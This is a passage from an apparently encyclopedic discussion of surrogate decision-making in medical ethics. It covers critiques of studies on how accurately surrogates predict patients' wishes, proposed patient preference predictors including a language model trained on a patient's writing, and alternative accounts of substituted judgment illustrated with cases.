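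Suppose, for example, that 60 out of 100 surrogates give a definite answer and 45 of them are right, while the other 40 are unsure. If 10 of the unsure surrogates' patients want treatment, counting "unsure" as "yes" gives 55 correct answers out of 100. If we leave out the unsure surrogates, the rest were right 75 per cent of the time. Where most of the patients want treatment, counting "unsure" as "yes" would make surrogates look better informed than they are.

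Broström and Johansson have a more basic objection, which is that such studies cannot test substituted judgment at all. Broström sets out their argument in four steps:

1. The decision that a patient would have made is merely hypothetical, so nobody can observe it and compare it with the surrogate's prediction.
2. Since substituted judgment is underspecified, the decision that matters may be one the patient would make in quite different conditions from those of the study.
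3. We should in fact imagine somewhat better conditions, with a patient who knows the relevant facts and has thought about them carefully.
4. For all the studies show, surrogates may be better at identifying what patients would decide in those conditions than at predicting what they say to a researcher.

Suppose a healthy woman filling in a questionnaire ticks "no" to a ventilator. Her son predicts that she would accept one for two weeks to see whether she improved, and the researchers mark him wrong. But she might have agreed with him if she had known that many patients in the condition described recover within two weeks. The researchers have measured what she prefers now about a situation she is not in, whereas substituted judgment requires him to predict what she would prefer if she could decide in that situation.

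The argument shows that the 68 per cent figure does not measure how often surrogates get the counterfactual right, but it gives no reason to think they get it right more often than that. A son who cannot predict his mother's answers to a researcher would need some special insight to know what she would say after long reflection. He might have it, since he may know her values better than he knows how she fills in forms, but someone would have to show this.

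Broström also thinks that researchers confuse a measure of good decisions with a method for making them. Even if the right decision is the one the patient would have made, telling relatives to predict it may not be the best way to reach it. Their poor predictions would then be a reason to change the instructions rather than the aim. Johansson and Broström (2014), in *Empirical Fallacies in the Debate on Substituted Judgment*, likewise conclude that three empirical objections give no reason to abandon substituted judgment.

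### Software that predicts the patient's choice

If surrogates predict poorly, a computer might do better. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would use the choices of people with similar characteristics, such as age and sex, to estimate what a patient wanted. But a patient may differ from other people of the same age and sex. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version, which would use a language model trained on material about the particular patient, including the patient's own writing. They argued that it was technically feasible and ethically desirable.

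A predictor of either kind needs examples of correct answers to learn from, and researchers need more of them to test it. These can only be choices people have made or answers they have given, so the objection to the studies of relatives applies here too. A program that matched patients' questionnaire answers 95 per cent of the time would be very good at predicting those answers, but they might not be the answers the patients would have given after thinking about the questions with all the facts.

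For most patients this may not matter much. A program that reliably predicted what someone would say if asked would be a great help to a daughter who had no idea what her father would say. If he had written for years about how much he valued his independence, the program's prediction might reflect this when his distressed family overlooked it.

Maria's case is harder. A program trained on thirty years of her letters would have learned mainly from what she wrote as a believer. We could add the letters from her last month and give them more weight, but we would have to decide how much more. Increasing their weight would move the program's predictions away from what Maria would have wanted at the height of her powers and toward what she would have wanted when she was last competent. We would still have to make this choice however accurate the program became. If we instead used a program trained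 only on people like her, we would have to decide whether to compare her with nuns or with former believers.

### Deciding without the counterfactual

Phillips and Wendler want to keep the name "substituted judgment" but stop treating it as a claim about what the patient would choose. Under their "endorsed life" approach, the surrogate picks the option that best promotes the kind of life the patient valued, including the influence the patient wanted to have on other people's lives. Asking what the patient would decide is still a useful rule of thumb, because people usually choose what fits their values, but it can mislead.

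Suppose a man often misjudged probabilities. If he were competent, he might refuse a good treatment because he misunderstood the risks, but his surrogate does not honour him by repeating the mistake. Or suppose he always avoided needles and now needs antibiotics through a drip. If he thought a life without needles was worth some risk to his health, the surrogate should take this seriously. If he avoided them for some other reason, such as a fear he wished he could overcome, the surrogate may accept the drip.

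This approach has the advantage of relying on what patients actually valued, and it does not require them to be conscious and unconscious at once. It also fits Mr B, whose way of life showed how much he cared about his independence. Phillips and Wendler limit it to patients who were once competent, so it does not apply to Storar. It does not fully settle Maria's case, because she valued a life of prayer for thirty years and then, for a month, thought it empty. Her surrogate would not have to ask what she would choose, but would still have to decide whether to promote the earlier or the later Maria's values.

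On another view, which Broström calls the "continuer view", the surrogate treats the patient's life as a story and writes an ending that fits what came before. If the patient is likely to recover, the surrogate could also look for a decision that the patient will later approve. For patients like Storar, Nagasawa considers using the best-interests test where substituted judgment gives no answer. He points out that this leaves a problem in borderline cases, where it is unclear which test applies and the two lead to opposite decisions.

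Broström suggests that we keep asking what the patient would have decided, but stop thinking that the value of asking lies in getting the answer right. When we try to see a choice from someone else's point of view, we show that we do not think our own is the only one that counts. A stranger who does this shows the patient respect, while a close relative may simply be continuing to care about a person who can no longer reply. A surrogate who did not care whether the answer was true would not be showing respect, but one who tried honestly and got it wrong would have done the patient no harm.

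This last claim is hard to accept when someone dies because of the mistake. If Fox had wanted the respirator and Father Eichner had sincerely misremembered what he said, Fox would have had a serious complaint. The claim is more plausible when the question of what the patient would have wanted has no definite answer. Maria's brother and the prioress could each think hard about what Maria would have wanted and disagree about the feeding tube, without either failing her. The doctors would still need to know which of the two had the authority to decide.
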